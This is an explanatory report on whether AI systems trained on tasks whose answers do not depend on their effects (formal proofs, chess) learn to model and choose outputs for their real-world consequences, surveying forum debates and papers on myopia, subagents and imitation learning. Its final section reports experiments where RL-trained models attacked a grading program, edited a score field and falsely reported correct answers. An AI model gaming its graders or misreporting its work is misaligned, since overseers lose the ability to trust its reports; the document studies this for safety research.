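# Do AI Models Trained on Tasks with Consequence-Independent Answers Represent the Effects of Their Outputs?

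## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Developers train most modern AI systems with a program that compares the system's answers with some standard and adjusts the system's weights, which are its internal numbers, so that later answers score better. For some tasks, the standard does not depend on what happens after the answer. For example, a proof is valid or invalid regardless of who reads it or what they do next. AI safety researchers disagree about what a system learns from such tasks. It may learn a *direct mapping*, which produces an answer from the input without predicting the answer's effects. Or it may come to represent how its answers change the world, and perhaps choose answers based on those changes. Participants in a 2024 forum exchange posed the question in roughly this form. The worry is that a system that chooses answers for their effects could pursue goals nobody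 gave it.

A network could be trained only to prove formal theorems. *Logic Before Language* (2026) describes almost this kind of training. Each input lists some premises, the statements derived so far and a goal, and the correct output is the next step of the derivation, which is added to the derived statements in the next input. The network in that paper goes on to learn ordinary language. If training stopped at the derivations instead, and mathematicians began to read the results, what could the network come to represent about the mathematicians?

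A model trained only on formal proofs would probably learn very little about mathematicians, since the proofs don't mention them. If people wrote the proofs, their habits would leave traces, such as a favourite lemma or an odd order of steps, and a large network might learn some of these because they help it predict the next line. It still would not have learned much about the people who read proofs. Real provers, however, are not trained on proofs alone. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) traces the recent history of the field through systems such as DeepSeek-Prover, a language model that its developers trained further on mathematical texts until it could write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The training text of such a model already includes information about mathematicians. The open question is whether the model connects what it has learned about them with the proof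 it is writing.

A model's outputs can affect the world whether or not the network represents those effects. For example, a proof can affect its reader even though its validity doesn't depend on the reader. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of the risks of powerful predictive systems, considers restricting such a system to machine-checkable proofs so that no valid output could do harm. It rejects the idea as unlikely to work, because people know how to formally verify few of the outputs they want, and any checking scheme probably has loopholes, especially once a human sees the output.

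### A loss that the answers cannot move

The training standard takes the form of a *loss*, a number that training tries to make small. For the prover it is an average over a fixed set of pairs:

$$L(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is the recorded correct answer, $f(x_i)$ is the network's answer, and $\ell$ is a penalty for the difference between the two answers. The pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ are fixed before training begins, and the network's outputs do not change them. In a *consequence-independent task*, the correct answer to a given input does not depend on what that answer will cause.

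Some developers replace the file of answers with a checker. The history in *Gödel's Poetry* also includes AlphaProof, which learned by reinforcement, with formal verification as the test of its proofs. The task is still consequence-independent, because the checker applies the same rules whatever effects a proof later has. But many proofs of one theorem can pass, so a checker allows the network more than one correct output, while a single stored answer would not.

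Other losses do move with the answers. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey situations in which releasing a model changes the data it will face. They write the expected loss as

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $z$ for a data point, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that arises once the model is in use. The weights appear twice, in the penalty and in the world that supplies the data. One of the survey's examples is a navigation system that names a side road as the fastest way home from a concert. Enough drivers believe it, the side road jams, and the forecast is wrong because people heard it. In another, a bank's model rates a customer as likely to default, the bank charges more interest, and the higher interest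 makes default more likely.

*Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) separates the two roles by defining a risk with two arguments, one for the decision under evaluation and one for the decision that shaped the population. If the set of pairs is fixed, the risk does not depend on the second argument. Publishing a good prover may change which theorems people type into it, but it does not change which proofs of a theorem are valid. The definition concerns the answer to a given input, so the prover still qualifies and the navigation system does not.

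### Effects inside the task and outside it

Players choose chess moves for their consequences, but these are positions on a board that follow from the rules, so chess is not the counterexample it appears to be. This report calls these *task-internal consequences*. A step in a derivation has them too, because it changes which statements are available for the next step. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, calls a chess program that searches far ahead a consequentialist over a narrow domain, because it selects moves by their forecast results but forecasts only the board. The article contrasts this with a chain of effects that extends beyond the board, in which the move wins the game, the game wins a tournament, the prize money rents a car, and the car goes to the supermarket for milk.

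Like the validity of a proof, the best move in a game position does not depend on the outside world, given perfect play by both sides. But if developers reward a program for beating one particular human, the best move also depends on facts about that person, such as their temper and blind spots.

Like the prover's task, predicting the next word of a fixed body of text has a consequence-independent answer, because the prediction cannot change what the author already wrote. Predicting the word correctly may still take knowledge of almost anything the text is about, including people.

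*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 report on the dangers of AI that can do large-scale science, calls a task outcome-oriented when people have to specify it by its result because they do not know the steps. Telling someone to bake a cake and leaving the method to them is more outcome-oriented than giving them exact instructions. Designing a new rocket is highly outcome-oriented, because the design is good if the rocket flies once somebody has built it. Developers could train a model on fixed pairs of old designs and flight records, but the answers they want from it afterwards would not be consequence-independent. The same is true of a model that learns from past stock prices and then publishes forecasts of future ones, because the forecasts can be self-fulfilling.

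When people grade a model's answers, the loss depends directly on how the answers affect them, because their reactions become the score. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for the final stage of training language models, rewards outputs for their downstream effects on evaluators' preferences. Whether a task is consequence-independent therefore does not depend on its subject matter. For example, learning to reproduce essay grades from an old file is a consequence-independent task, but learning to write essays from the reactions of a live panel of readers is not.

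### Knowing, forecasting and choosing

"Does the system model the world?" can mean several things, and arguments about it often switch between these meanings. A *world model* is an internal structure from which one can predict states of an environment or the results of actions in it. An *output-effect model* is the part of a world model that covers how the system's own outputs change the world outside the task. *Effect-sensitive choice* means choosing an output partly because of its expected effects.

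A system can have a rich world model and no output-effect model. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, describe an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whose accurate world model includes the system it runs on. The oracle does not connect that system to itself, the thing making the prediction. A prover built on a language model could be in the same position. It might encode that mathematicians referee papers and that some now read computer-written proofs, without connecting these facts to the proof it is writing.

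People can foresee the effects of what they say without choosing their words to bring about those effects. A doctor reading out a test result, for example, can foresee that the patient will be upset and still read out the same number. Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that works in a similar way. It would forecast the downstream effects of its own published outputs as it forecasts anything else, but its answers would depend only on its data, its prior assumptions and its form. Their definitions and proofs are enough to show that this combination is coherent, but whether ordinary training tends to produce it is an empirical question.

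Effect-sensitive choice needs at least a crude output-effect model, but a system without one can behave as if it were choosing this way. Arbital points out that a program that learns the video game Pong by reinforcement may not predict what happens if it moves the paddle to a given place. It may simply repeat what won before, and an observer would still say that it moves the paddle in order to win. A system can acquire habits of this sort that act on the outside world only if something in its training favoured those outside effects.

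A consequence-independent question can still get an answer chosen for its consequences. Rubi and Johannes imagine a person asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The question is about fiction, but the person may well pick the answer their friends will like best.

### Why the loss leaves the matter open

Three provers could return the same proofs on the training set but differ internally. The first maps premises to proofs directly. The second also carries information about mathematicians that plays no part in its proofs. The third forecasts how readers will react, and its forecasts happen to favour the stored answer on every training theorem. $L(f)$ is the same for all three, so comparing their losses cannot distinguish them.

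If the forecasting prover ever gave a wrong step for its effect on a reader, its loss would rise and training would discourage the habit. But if a network's sensitivity to effects never changes its training answers, the loss does not penalize it. A checker that accepts any valid proof leaves more room for this sensitivity, because a network could choose among valid proofs by a reader's likely reaction without raising its loss.

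This situation is called *underspecification*, meaning that several learned solutions fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. They trained copies of production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights. The copies scored about the same on new data like the training data, but differently on stress tests, which probe particular aspects of behaviour. In a smaller experiment in *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026), ten networks from different random starts also matched noiseless data equally well inside the training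 region but tended to disagree outside it.

Neither experiment tested for output-effect models. They show that training can reach the same loss with different learned solutions, which makes the three provers a realistic possibility but does not show which is likely.

When several solutions fit the training data equally well, better data can sometimes determine which one a model learns. The language models in *Facts in Stats* (2025) reached perfect accuracy on their training distribution whether they saw facts in few kinds of context or many, but those that saw few failed in new contexts. Greater variety led training to solutions that generalized. More variety among theorems would likewise expose more cases in which a concern for effects spoils a proof. But it would not add cases where the right answer depends on the answer's effects, because the right answer in mathematics never depends on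 who reads it. Rubi and Johannes make a similar point about predictors that learn from historical records. The data contain no case in which the prediction affected the outcome, so it is unclear how the predictor will behave when its predictions can affect outcomes.

When several solutions have equal loss, the learning process's *inductive bias*, its preference for some solutions over others, determines which one it reaches. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains why some such bias must exist. Neural networks can approximate arbitrary functions, so their ability to fit the training data cannot by itself account for good answers on new inputs. The dispute over direct mappings is largely about which solutions this bias favors.

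A direct mapping could be confused with a *shortcut*, a learned rule that scores well in training without capturing the structure the task was meant to teach. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. A prover with a direct mapping, however, might have learned logic thoroughly and simply produce its proofs without considering their effect on readers.

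### Three senses of myopia

Much of the earlier discussion of this topic used the word "myopia" in several senses, which the forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes. A model is cognitively myopic if it does not think about the future at all. It is value-myopic if it values only the accuracy of its next prediction. It is consequence-blind if it chooses outputs independently of their effects on the future.

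The post finds that pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, encourages neither cognitive nor value myopia. Predicting the next move in a written-out chess game rewards thinking several moves ahead. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, computation at one word also remains available when the model predicts later words, so training shapes early computation to serve later predictions. For example, on reading "The Eiffel Tower", a model begins to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, though the next word is almost certainly "is". The post also describes preliminary experiments in which its author and colleagues trained models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters while preventing later predictions from shaping earlier computation. Performance fell minimally in the smallest model and more in larger ones, but the post gives no figures.

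According to the post, pretraining on human text is still consequence-blind because the text already exists. A commenter's toy model shows how a network can prepare for the future without any pressure to steer it. Each training example is a triple $(x, z_1, z_2)$. A shared component $f$ summarises $x$, a component $g_1$ predicts $z_1$ from the summary, and a component $g_2$ predicts $z_2$ from the summary and the true $z_1$. Suppose $z_2$ is always 0 when $z_1$ is 0, and hard to predict when $z_1$ is 1. Training doesn't push $g_1$ to answer "0" more often to make $g_2$'s task easier, because $g_2$ receives the true $z_1$ whatever $g_1$ answers. But $f$ is trained for both predictions, so if its capacity is limited, it will give up some accuracy on $z_1$ to gain accuracy on $z_2$. If $g_2$ received the network's own guess during training instead of the true $z_1$, $f$ would come under pressure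 to influence that guess.

The post uses "consequence-blind" mainly for the goal of training, and warns that a model may not inherit the property. It adds that the goal itself is only partly consequence-blind once the training text includes the output of language models. Rubi and Johannes use the word for predictors, where it describes what the finished system does, and call the opposite kind consequence-aware. If "consequence-blind" is kept for predictors, training needs its own term. Bengio and colleagues call training *consequence-invariant* when no update to the model, and no selection among models, depends on what deployed outputs cause. A company could easily break the selection condition by accident if it trained ten provers on the same file of proofs, released them all, and kept the one whose customers renewed their subscriptions. Every loss was computed over fixed pairs, but the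 choice of prover still depended on how its proofs affected the people who read them.

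## The case that models learn a direct mapping

The claim that models learn a direct mapping by default comes from the forum discussion under *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a report by Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett. They expect any AI capable of hard, novel science to pursue outcomes in the world. A commenter objected that an AI is dangerous in the most direct way only when it gives an output because of the effects that output will have. The commenter predicted that ordinary training on problems whose solutions need not depend on those effects will more likely produce an AI that maps data to solutions without modeling the future, because that mapping is simpler. Gillen and Barnett never disputed that such a system is possible.

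One of Gillen and Barnett's own definitions makes the commenter's condition exact. They call a goal consequentialist if, once an observer knows the later state of the world $s$, learning which actions $a$ led there reveals nothing more about whether the goal $g$ was met:

$$P(g\mid s,a)=P(g\mid s)$$

When the action $a$ is a proof and the goal $g$ is its validity, the roles switch:

$$P(g\mid s,a)=P(g\mid a)$$

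Even an accurate forecast of $s$ then doesn't help the prover get the answer right, and making one uses up weights and computation.

The commenter also thought that a system that already cared about the future would acquire further aims as means to its ends. But something must first make the system care, and the loss on a consequence-independent task does not do so. The commenter made an exception for an AI that rewrites itself, since even a faint preference about the outside world could lead it to strengthen that preference, while its other habits would not lead it to preserve them.

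### Chess and wasted capacity

The commenter's main example was a chess network. The commenter argued that using capacity for anything other than chess leaves less for chess, so gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, selects against it. Considering the outside world might eventually help the network if it became good enough at it to subvert the training process. But the ability would first have to develop through a long stage in which it only hurt performance, and training would remove it during that stage. If the network had spare capacity, considering the outside world would neither hurt nor help performance, so it could arise only by chance or as a by-product of thinking about chess. The commenter concluded that the network's size makes no difference, and that the same holds for mathematics that does not concern the real world or the AI itself.

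The argument is much weaker when a network has plenty of capacity. Without pressure against representing things outside the task, the network can keep whatever representations it started with. This matters mainly for a prover that starts as a language model, because a chess network that starts from random weights has little to keep.

The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* restates the capacity argument and adds that a chess bot does not bait weak opponents into mistakes or look for more games to win. The second observation is uninformative, because a program that can only output legal moves has no way to look for more games. A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Gillen and Barnett's report, replied that chess systems are safe instead because they have so few possible outputs that people can list and check them all in advance. The staff member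 guessed, without having looked into it, that most theorem provers are basically safe too. Another commenter cited an estimate that AlphaGo, the Go program, had about 8.2 million parameters, which is probably too few for a detailed model of the world. A chess position also contains no evidence of a world outside the game.

A large prover built on a language model has an enormous range of outputs and billions of weights, and it has been trained on plenty of text about the world, so only the claim about training pressure applies to it. The behaviour of chess programs cannot confirm that claim, because the other explanations account for that behaviour equally well.

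Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, tested something close to the capacity argument. They asked why transformers trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, compute features that do not help with that token. For any position in a text and any layer of the network, they split the training signal into three parts:

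$$\nabla L=\nabla L_{\text{direct}}+\nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}}+\nabla L_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct part comes from the prediction made at that position. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions that draw on what the network computed there. The shared part comes from computations that bypass that point but use the same weights, which a transformer applies at every position.

In one toy task, the first half of each sequence was random, and the second half consisted of the tokens that had most often followed the token "A". Noticing an "A" does not help to predict the random half, but normally trained networks still represented it there. They represented it least reliably when the researchers cut off both the pre-cached and the shared signal, and they never learned the task without the pre-cached signal. The researchers also trained a network on the board game Othello. For squares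 that do not affect the next legal moves, the 95% interval for the influence of the direct signal was −4.69 to 2.74, which includes zero, while the interval for the shared signal was 2.93 to 9.91.

These results count against the idea that gradient descent removes features that don't help produce the immediate answer. They are consistent with the commenter's underlying point, because the extra features came from signals that lowered the loss elsewhere. A prover built on a language model, however, was also trained on a great deal of human writing. A circuit that predicts how readers react would help predict the replies in a mathematician's correspondence, and the same weights run when the model writes a proof. Rofin and colleagues measured sharing between positions in a sequence, so extending their result to different kinds of text is a guess, though the mechanism would be the same. If the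 guess is right, further training on proofs would not favor building such a circuit, but it might not remove an existing one.

### Two meanings of "simpler"

One solution can be simpler than another because it has a shorter description or because it takes less computation per answer. A solution's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that carries it out. A solution with a short description can still require an enormous amount of computation. A short program can define perfect chess by trying every legal continuation to the end of the game and choosing the best move, but no computer could finish that search from the opening position. A trained chess network has a much longer description, with millions of stored numbers, but it answers quickly.

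Forecasting how mathematicians will react to every step of a proof would take a lot of computation. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so forecasting would leave less for other work. The forecasting procedure might still have a short description, because a network that already has a world model needs only some way of using it. The direct mapping therefore keeps its advantage in computation, but its advantage in description length shrinks as the network learns more about the world.

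The case for a direct mapping therefore depends partly on which kind of simplicity training favours. On one common account, gradient descent tends to find functions with short descriptions because they use fewer weights or still work when some weights are inaccurate, so more settings of the weights produce them. If so, training favours short descriptions, and the direct mapping's advantage is less certain by that measure.

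A limit on computation might not exclude goal-directed parts either. The forum post *Open question* asks whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain a "daemon", a component that pursues its own goal and predicts well only because good predictions serve that goal. The smallest circuit for a hard task might do some learning as it runs, and some participants in the later discussion found it plausible that this learning could produce a daemon, although intuitively, deleting the goal-seeking part should leave a smaller circuit that makes the same predictions.

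In the 2024 discussion, Gillen and Barnett's side disputed the claim of simplicity. They accepted that solutions to chess and formal proof search need not depend on effects, but denied that this holds for useful science, such as designing a rocket that flies. They also considered an AI that designs its rocket for a hypothetical world, similar enough to ours to determine whether the rocket flies but unconnected to the actual future. This AI would still choose the design by its consequences in that world, much as a chess program chooses moves by the positions they lead to. The commenter more or less accepted this picture for engineering problems. Gillen and Barnett's side did not see why this approach was simpler, since it seemed equally complex in description length and computation.

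The objection seems right. Working out if a rocket will hold together takes the same physics and calculations whether the rocket is hypothetical or real.

The commenter then restated the claim more narrowly, saying that if a problem does not need to depend on the real effects of the output, it is simpler to solve it without considering them. The commenter added that a simulated world could come riskily close to the real one if it included too much, such as detailed political risks of other people blocking a fusion reactor's construction.

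In this form, the claim is almost trivially true. A prover that predicts how its readers will respond, then gives the answer it would have given anyway, does all the work of the direct prover and more, so it is longer and slower. A preference for simplicity therefore doesn't favor adding a forecast of real effects to a solution that already works. But this version of the claim doesn't compare solutions with different designs. A general-purpose planner that treats proving a theorem as one more goal to achieve in the world might have a shorter description than a large collection of proof tactics, even though neither contains the other.

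Gillen and Barnett's side also doubted that the amount of computation required matters much here. They thought a system's usefulness depends mainly on how well it generalises to new obstacles.

### Knowing about Earth without a model of one's effects on it

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, a paper that appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2025, identify the extra machinery more exactly. They discuss imitation learners, systems trained to predict what a person would do next, which include language models in pretraining. One of the arguments they try to refute comes from a 2008 essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. As they reconstruct it, very good prediction requires decisions about what to attend to, and those decisions serve the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to reach with control over humanity, so whatever part of the system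 directs its attention would seek that control. Cohen and Hutter call this part the subagent, and reply in seven steps:

- **A.** An agent with a goal must have beliefs about the consequences of its actions.
- **B.** If two models of those consequences both fit past experience and one is much simpler, the agent is unlikely to take the complicated one seriously.
- **C.** Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the subagent uses Model M, in which its actions control a computer on Earth. A much simpler Model N is available.
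- **D.** In Model N, actions affect only a small computational environment, and nothing that happens after the current computation ends.
- **E.** The subagent's actions have never had a visible effect outside that environment before the computation finished.
- **F.** Model N is therefore good enough to explain the consequences of everything the subagent has done.
- **G.** The subagent will not understand its actions as affecting the outside world.

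The subagent's actions here are choices such as which part of a text to consult next. For each choice $a$ it needs an estimate $q(a)$ of how accurate the final prediction will be, and the two models produce that estimate differently:

$$\text{Model N: } q(a)=\mathrm{acc}\big(C(a)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{Model M: } q(a)=\mathrm{acc}\big(W[k\leftarrow a]\big)$$

Here $C(a)$ is the computation after the choice, $W$ is a model of Earth, and $[k\leftarrow a]$ means changing the state of one computer $k$ in that model to match the choice. A subagent that uses Model N still has a world model of Earth, because it has to predict people who live there, but it has no output-effect model.

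Cohen and Hutter argue that even a very good model of Earth does not provide Model M without added complexity. Such a model includes the computer, the subagent and the effects of the subagent's actions, but only for the actions the subagent actually takes. Suppose the subagent is deciding whether to consult a document's title or its last sentence, and will in fact consult the title. A complete history of Earth includes a computer consulting the title, but not what would have happened otherwise. To predict that, Model M has to locate the right computer in its picture of Earth and alter its state, which Cohen and Hutter call surgery. No law of physics determines where an action should enter a model or where an observation should come out, so these connections have to be specified separately, which always adds complexity.

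They do not put a figure on the added complexity. Picking one computer out of ten billion takes a little over 33 bits, since $\log_2 10^{10}\approx 33.2$, and matching the subagent's choices to the states of that machine would take more. Formal versions of Occam's razor typically halve a hypothesis's starting credibility for each extra bit of description, so 33 bits would make Model M about ten billion times less credible than Model N at the outset. That penalty would stand as long as both models fit the evidence equally well, but ten observations that were each ten times likelier under Model M would cancel it. Gradient descent follows such a rule only roughly, if at all. Even so, the argument depends heavily on step E, the claim that no such observation ever arrives.

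Cohen and Hutter also give an argument that does not depend on counting bits. They expect a subagent to exist only to the extent that it helps the predictor, and modelling what happens after its job is done would waste capacity. This is the same as the capacity argument from chess, and it has the same weakness when capacity is plentiful.

### When outside effects become visible

Cohen and Hutter defend step E by pointing out that engineers design computers to carry out the encoded computation and do nothing else. A computation might still affect the outside world through a side channel, an unintended physical leak. But an accidental leak with visible results is very unlikely, and a subagent that does not think its actions reach outside has no reason to look for one. This defence is convincing for pretraining on a fixed body of text, because the next input comes from the file regardless of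 what the network predicted.

Later training can make step E false. Developers now train many models to use tools, so that a model writes a command, a program runs it, and the result appears in the model's next input. If the command sends a message and the next input contains a person's reply, that input includes an effect outside the computation, which Model N cannot explain. But a prover that sends each step to a proof checker and receives error messages gets information only about consequences internal to the task, which Model N would explain if it were extended slightly to include the checker.

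Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation learners and contrast them with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider dangerous. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive base model. The argument about Model N therefore covers the base model of such a system. For the finished system, much depends on which outside effects its later training made visible.

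Pretraining text may weaken the argument even without tools, because the internet contains many accounts of people acting on what an AI told them. Strictly speaking, these accounts do not contradict step E, because the network is trained on them as recorded text about some other system. Cohen and Hutter make a related point about stories in which a superintelligent AI takes over the world. They argue that a good predictor should not treat its data as coming from inside such a story when people on Earth wrote the data, unless someone deliberately prompts it with the start of one. Even then, they argue, it would imitate a human author, who does not know how to take over the world.

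Still, such texts make Model M easier to learn. A network that has learned how a chatbot's answers affect their readers already has most of what an output-effect model needs, and only has to connect this knowledge to the computation it is running. Cohen and Hutter doubt that it would make the connection on its own, because an agent can act well without identifying itself with any part of the world, as current planning algorithms apparently do. Their point is plausible for a model that only predicts text, but less so for an assistant trained to describe itself as a language model talking to a user.

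### What the training signal can carry

Another argument for the direct mapping concerns the feedback used in learning and does not depend on which solution is simpler. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that a trained system is an agent only if its learning process was sensitive to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later.

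In supervised learning, the feedback for each input is the correct output, and the next input arrives regardless of what the system did. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, could not learn to label a panda in a way that would get it an easier picture next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward, and the next input depends on the last output. Butlin's main example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and after each action it adjusts that estimate in the direction of

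$$R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the new state, $a'$ is the best action available there, and $\gamma$ is a factor that discounts later rewards. Suppose a move earns no points but leads to a position from which a high score is possible. Then $Q(s',a')$ is large, so the estimate for the move rises even though $R$ is zero. Over many games the credit passes back along the whole sequence of moves. The loss over fixed pairs, $L(f)$, has no term through which a later state could affect the score.

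Butlin argues that language models cannot learn to exploit the effects of their outputs during pretraining, because those outputs do not affect their later inputs. When people use the finished model to write a long text, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so an ability to plan for this would be useful. But pretraining did not reward the model for acquiring that ability.

Butlin's distinction does not quite match the one between consequence-independent tasks and others. A program that learns proof search by reinforcement can be an agent on Butlin's definition, although its steps have consequences only within the task. Butlin also discusses bandit problems, in which a system repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and its choices leave the environment unchanged. Systems that solve these are not generally agents on this definition. But if the options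 are headlines and the reward is a click, training will favour the headline with the strongest effect on readers, even though the system never learns to influence its own inputs. For output effects, it matters more whether anything outside the task affects the score.

The direct mapping is harder to defend for a model trained to imitate an agent. Developers could record what a reinforcement learning system does in every state and train a second system to copy it. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its own learning process was never sensitive to instrumental value, which explains the copy's behaviour only through the origin of its training data. This argument concerns how the copy was trained and leaves open how it works. A copy that forecast the results of its moves could match the records as well as one that had learned a separate response to each state, and it might do better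 in any states the records did not cover.

Human writing records many attempts to get something from a reader. Predicting the next word of a begging letter or a sales pitch may require modeling how the author expected the reader to react. Butlin accepts that a chatbot trained on human dialogue could be good at predicting how a user would respond to a remark. To choose its remarks for their effects, it would need only a way to evaluate the resulting conversations and to act on those evaluations. As far as Butlin's argument goes, pretraining provides neither of these, but it does provide much of what else the chatbot would need.

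Gillen once reasoned much as the commenter did. In a later summary, Gillen recalls thinking that people could benefit from language models without danger of misalignment, because the models are useful without seeming to contain any algorithm that chooses actions for their outcomes. Gillen still calls this "pretty much correct" for the models it described, but considers it a mistake to have extended it to useful superhuman capabilities. Gillen argues that those require a model of why certain actions lead to certain outcomes, because a system without one could not succeed when it met new obstacles.

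## The case that useful tasks bring consequences back in

Critics of the direct mapping mostly accept it for chess and, with reservations, for formal proof. They argue that useful work is different, for four reasons. People may be able to describe success only by what happens after someone uses the answer. Whoever scores an answer is part of the world, so training may reward the answer's effect on the scorer. A capable system may work out its own situation from its data. General problem-solving skill, including skill at prediction, may bring goal-directed search with it. Any of these could hold without the others, and some would give a system more knowledge of the world without any tendency to act on it.

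### Success that only the future can settle

Developers can easily define a solution in chess or formal proof without mentioning the future, but Gillen argues that nobody knows how to do that for a cancer treatment. Developers can describe the treatment they want only by its result, a patient who is later alive, healthy and not traumatized. Gillen leaves open whether another definition exists, but thinks it would probably be complicated.

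Designing a fusion rocket raises the same problem. A part can look sound in a drawing but fail because the metal is too weak once formed into shape. Gillen asks how a system could know to avoid that part without considering what would happen to the finished rocket. The design's quality depends on whether the rocket flies without exploding, but not on how the launch affects the manufacturer's share price.

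Engineers judge many designs without forecasting each one from scratch. They can look up the load that a steel beam of a given size will bear, because somebody has already condensed many tests into a rule. A system trained on old designs could learn thousands of such rules, and applying them would be a direct mapping. But *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* is about research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, where existing rules don't cover the obstacles. There are too many obstacles, and they are too unlike earlier ones, for a system to store an answer to each. Successful new strategies share the property that they lead to the desired outcome.

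Gillen and Barnett add that rules that ignore outcomes tend to have loopholes. For example, a ban on explicitly false statements still permits misleading true ones. Legal systems define murder by outcome, intent and causal influence, because a ban on recognizably murderous actions would not slow down a determined murderer.

If this is right, a system that does such research needs a world model and some way to compare designs by their results. It does not yet need an output-effect model, because a forecast that a turbine blade will crack, for example, is about the blade and not about the effects of giving the forecast.

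### Designing for a hypothetical world

Gillen called designing for a hypothetical world "a (kind of) loophole", because that world could differ so much from ours that pursuing a bad goal in it would not produce coherent action here. The idea is useful whether or not it is simpler than forecasting the real future.

Let $d$ be a design and $u$ a score for how well things turn out. Let $H$ be the hypothetical world, and let $W$ be the model of Earth from Cohen and Hutter's argument, in which $k$ is the computer the system runs on. The two kinds of planner then solve different problems:

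$$\text{hypothetical: }\max_d\;u\big(H(d)\big)\qquad\qquad\text{real: }\max_d\;u\big(W[k\leftarrow d]\big)$$

The design can appear in $H$ as a finished rocket on a launch pad, but in $W$ it first appears as a file on a computer. People then read the file, approve the budget and order the parts before the rocket is built, and the second planner can raise its score by influencing them.

A hypothetical world comes too close to the real one when it includes people who might object to the design. If the commenter's fusion reactor simulation includes local residents, a reactor they never notice scores better than a safer one they fight, and the search might settle on a design that keeps its hazards out of the planning documents. The simulation is useful only if its residents behave like real ones, so a design that deceives them will probably deceive the real residents too. The result is much the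 same as with effect-sensitive choice, even though the system has no output-effect model and nothing in it refers to the real residents.

Less dramatic details of a task can also require a model to represent the people who will read its output. Another participant in the discussion described an ambitious version of the task as writing instructions with which a team of moderately competent engineers could launch a fusion rocket on the first try. Such instructions must suit their readers, so the simulation would have to include engineers who misread drawings and skip steps. It would then model, in a narrow way, how a document affects people. The commenter instead distinguished a design based on general principles, which is probably safe, from one tightly tuned to produce an exact effect in the real world.

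The hypothetical world also has to be accurate. Barnett doubted in 2024 that existing simulations were good enough for designing a fusion rocket, and expected that improving them would require contact with the real world. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the same difficulty in an online conversation in September 2021. Ngo was more hopeful about systems that solve intellectual problems without pursuing goals in the world. Yudkowsky pointed out that designing an experiment is planning, because the scientist searches for a setup whose consequences will distinguish between hypotheses. A system that chooses its own experiments therefore needs an output-effect model that covers at least its instruments, and it chooses actions for their effects on those instruments.

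Yudkowsky's intermediate case was a system that analyses only observations it had no part in causing, such as data from a particle collider that other people built and ran. He accepted that this would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". Developers could also freeze the hypothetical world and forbid new measurements. Gillen described such a system as a planner somewhat detached from reality, which cannot learn anything or consider new obstacles. It would avoid most real effects, but it could not do much of the research that Gillen and Barnett have in mind.

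The argument does not depend on companies also putting the AI in charge of procurement and contracts. Gillen and Barnett's side confirmed this in reply to a commenter, although they expect economic pressure in that direction.

### The grader as part of the world

Developers who cannot write down what makes a design good usually ask someone to judge it. Barnett argued that no mathematical formula can give a document an objective score for "scientific value", so a person reads the research and considers how it fits the rest of the project, whether it helps with their own goals and whether it is convincing. The score records that person's reaction, even if the research is about distant galaxies. Barnett concluded only that the system could not score well without some conception of the people who assign the score, not that it would pursue the score for its own sake. The commenter agreed that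 this was a reason for concern.

The score $r$ for an output $a$ has two parts, the output's true quality $V$ and the grader's error $e$:

$$r(a)=V(a)+e(a)$$

Training raises $r$ through whichever part is easier to raise. When a program checks formal proofs, $e(a)$ is zero unless the program has a bug, which the prover may learn to exploit instead of proving the theorem. When a person has one afternoon to read a hundred-page design, $e(a)$ can be large and may depend on the document's tone or on what the reader hoped to find.

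IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments with faulty graders that a team led by Pin-Yu Chen presented at a machine learning conference in 2026. The team built four training environments with deliberate loopholes and used reinforcement learning to train language models in them. They measured how well the models did the intended task, how often they cheated, and how many training steps it took for a new exploit to become the usual strategy.

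In one environment, the models had to submit code to an automated evaluation program, and they learned to attack the program instead, for example by changing a score field directly. In another, they answered questions and reported whether their answers were correct. When audits were infrequent, they learned to report success even when their answers were wrong. Nobody had instructed them to cheat, and more capable models cheated more often.

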